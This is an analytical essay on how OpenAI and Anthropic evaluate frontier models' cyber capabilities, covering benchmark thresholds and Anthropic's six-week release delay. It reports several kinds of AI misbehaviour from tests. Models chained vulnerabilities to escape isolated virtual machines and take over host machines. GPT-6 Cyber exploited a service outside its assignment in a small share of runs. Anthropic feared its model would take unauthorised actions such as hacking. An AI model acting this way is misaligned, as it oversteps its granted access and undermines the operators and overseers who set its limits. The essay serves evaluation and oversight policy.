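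On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra with extra training in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. OpenAI rated it Critical too, but this time restricted access. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, reports that only a few approved customers would get it at first, because of concerns that it could make cyberattacks much more powerful if misused. The broadcaster CNA adds that OpenAI planned to extend access to all approved Daybreak Red customers over the following weeks.

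OpenAI's researchers had used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla classed as high severity. According to CNA, the model also helped them develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. These figures show how productive the model can be when experts use it, but they are weaker evidence that it can work alone, as the definition of Critical requires. Some of the evidence also came from several models working together. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that, in controlled tests, GPT-6 Cyber and other OpenAI models combined vulnerabilities to escape isolated virtual machines and take over the host computers.

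GPT-6 Cyber's ExploitGym score shows that a hard benchmark can be a poor rule-out test. The model exploited the specified flaw in 48.5% of tasks, compared with 32.1% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. A developer that cleared any model scoring below 50% would have cleared GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI considers Critical. ExploitGym is still useful for comparing strong models.

The general-purpose and specialist models have the same rating but different access, as Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber did in August. OpenAI decides access partly by how readily a model will help with attacks, so reliable refusals and monitoring matter as much as the capability rating. OpenAI also wants evidence that its models stay within the limits set for them. In a test that tempted GPT-6 Cyber to exploit a service outside its assignment, the model did not do so in any run with safety instructions or in 99.93% of runs without them, a low failure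 rate that would still mean about 70 violations in 100,000 similar runs.

Critical is the highest cyber level in OpenAI's framework, so a harder test cannot clear future models that reach it by showing that they fall short of the next level. Tests can still clear weaker models or measure what safeguards must withstand. Much of the remaining evidence is not public. OpenAI's leadership judged Astra's safeguards sufficient based on an internal report, and the company published only a summary because the full version could help attackers. That is a sensible reason for secrecy, but it makes the decision harder for outsiders to check.

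### Anthropic's judgement and the six-week delay

The only fixed pass mark Anthropic has set for its pwn tasks was near 100%, and it dropped that mark in May 2025. By the time it released Claude Opus 4.5 that November, its cyber tests were mostly saturated. One critic of that model's system card agreed that the model was very likely below a dangerous level of cyber capability, but would have been much less sure from the card alone. The critic relied partly on evidence from outside the card and partly on the assumption that the model was not a big jump from earlier ones.

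The critic wanted Anthropic to state a threshold for cyber or explain how it had reached its judgement. Anthropic could also say that it was no longer judging the question and was only guessing that the model was safe. That would be less reassuring, but readers would know how much to trust the conclusion.

Assuming continuity from one model to the next is reasonable when the new model is only slightly better. It is much riskier when capability rises quickly, as it did between Sol and Astra, which were released eight weeks apart. Anthropic's models had also improved a great deal by 2026. An easy or medium pwn task is very unlikely to rule anything out for a model as strong as Claude Mythos Preview was in AISI's tests.

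On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay its latest model by six weeks. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company did so because, without stronger safeguards, attackers would be more likely to misuse the model and it would be more likely to take unauthorised actions such as hacking. Anthropic had found that its classifiers for detecting misuse were not good enough for more capable models. It also limited its own employees' use of the model while it strengthened monitoring and controls.

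None of these reasons refers to a score on a capability test. Anthropic seems to have assumed the model was capable enough to need better safeguards, and asked whether those safeguards were ready. Its judgements about capability must still have played some part, since it said more capable models require a higher standard. But a rule-out test would not have helped Anthropic decide when to end the delay.

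The decision on whether to extend the delay also lacks a pass mark. Amodei said that Anthropic could extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", but he did not say what level of performance would satisfy the company. Anthropic could set a pass mark by stating, for example, what share of harmful requests its classifiers must catch when skilled testers try to evade them.

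Outside review could partly make up for this. Johnson reports that Anthropic has given evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access" to its models, and they may be able to examine evidence that would be unsafe to publish. Amodei also suggested that new legislation could let a federal centre decide when developers should pause training, which would leave less of the judgement to the companies. Both measures would reduce the influence of a developer's commercial interest in releasing the model, but neither would make the judgement more precise.

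### Replacing tests and setting thresholds

A developer that replaces each test once its model passes can keep finding tasks that the model fails. If passing never has a consequence, the developer is looking for an excuse to release the model. But replacing a test can also be reasonable, because a saturated test no longer distinguishes dangerous models from harmless ones. The Frontier Model Forum's 2025 guidance recommends moving to harder tests when simpler ones become inconclusive.

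OpenAI's record fits the second description better. After rating GPT-5.3-Codex High, OpenAI added safeguards and used harder tests for the next level. It replaced VulnLMP in the same card where it rated Astra Critical, so the change did not lower Astra's rating. Anthropic is more open to the criticism. It stressed pwn tasks in May 2025, then cited failures on expert-level challenges and simulated networks that September. It had not said what would follow if a model passed either kind of test.

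OpenAI's changes still make its ratings harder to compare. It retired VulnLMP without reporting a result for Astra, so readers cannot see how Astra would have done on the test that had cleared Sol. It handled this better in biology, where the Astra card includes final results for two tests that OpenAI was retiring and describes their faults. In one, the name of a setting had revealed that each question had only one right answer. OpenAI had started replacing these tests before it evaluated Astra, so it could not have chosen the replacements in response to Astra's scores.

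OpenAI also gives numerical thresholds for its new biology tests, such as 0.75 on a test of predicting how viruses enter cells. It based them on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and calls them preliminary because setting them was difficult. It gives no thresholds for the cyber benchmarks behind Astra's Critical rating. If a rough threshold is useful in biology despite the uncertainty, one would probably be useful in cyber too.

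Developers have reasons to avoid fixed numbers. Tests saturate quickly, scores depend on elicitation, and OpenAI warns that its results are only a lower bound on what a model can do. A badly chosen number can also mislead, as the 50% mark on ExploitGym would have. The critic of the Opus 4.5 card found a similar fault in Anthropic's staff survey on automated AI research. Anthropic's standard allowed it to rule the capability out as long as most respondents thought the model could not replace a junior researcher. This was too lenient, because the model would have met the standard even if a quarter of respondents had thought it could, which would have been considerable evidence of danger. In the actual survey, none of the 18 respondents thought so.

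These problems are reasons to choose a threshold carefully and leave a margin, but they do not justify having no threshold. A developer can say before testing what result would change its decision, and that result need not be a benchmark percentage. For a test like VulnLMP, it could commit to dropping the rule-out after one working exploit against a hardened product in its standard configuration. For tests on real systems, it could specify the targets, the computing budget and the amount of human help in advance. It could still overrule the result with other evidence, but it would have to explain why.
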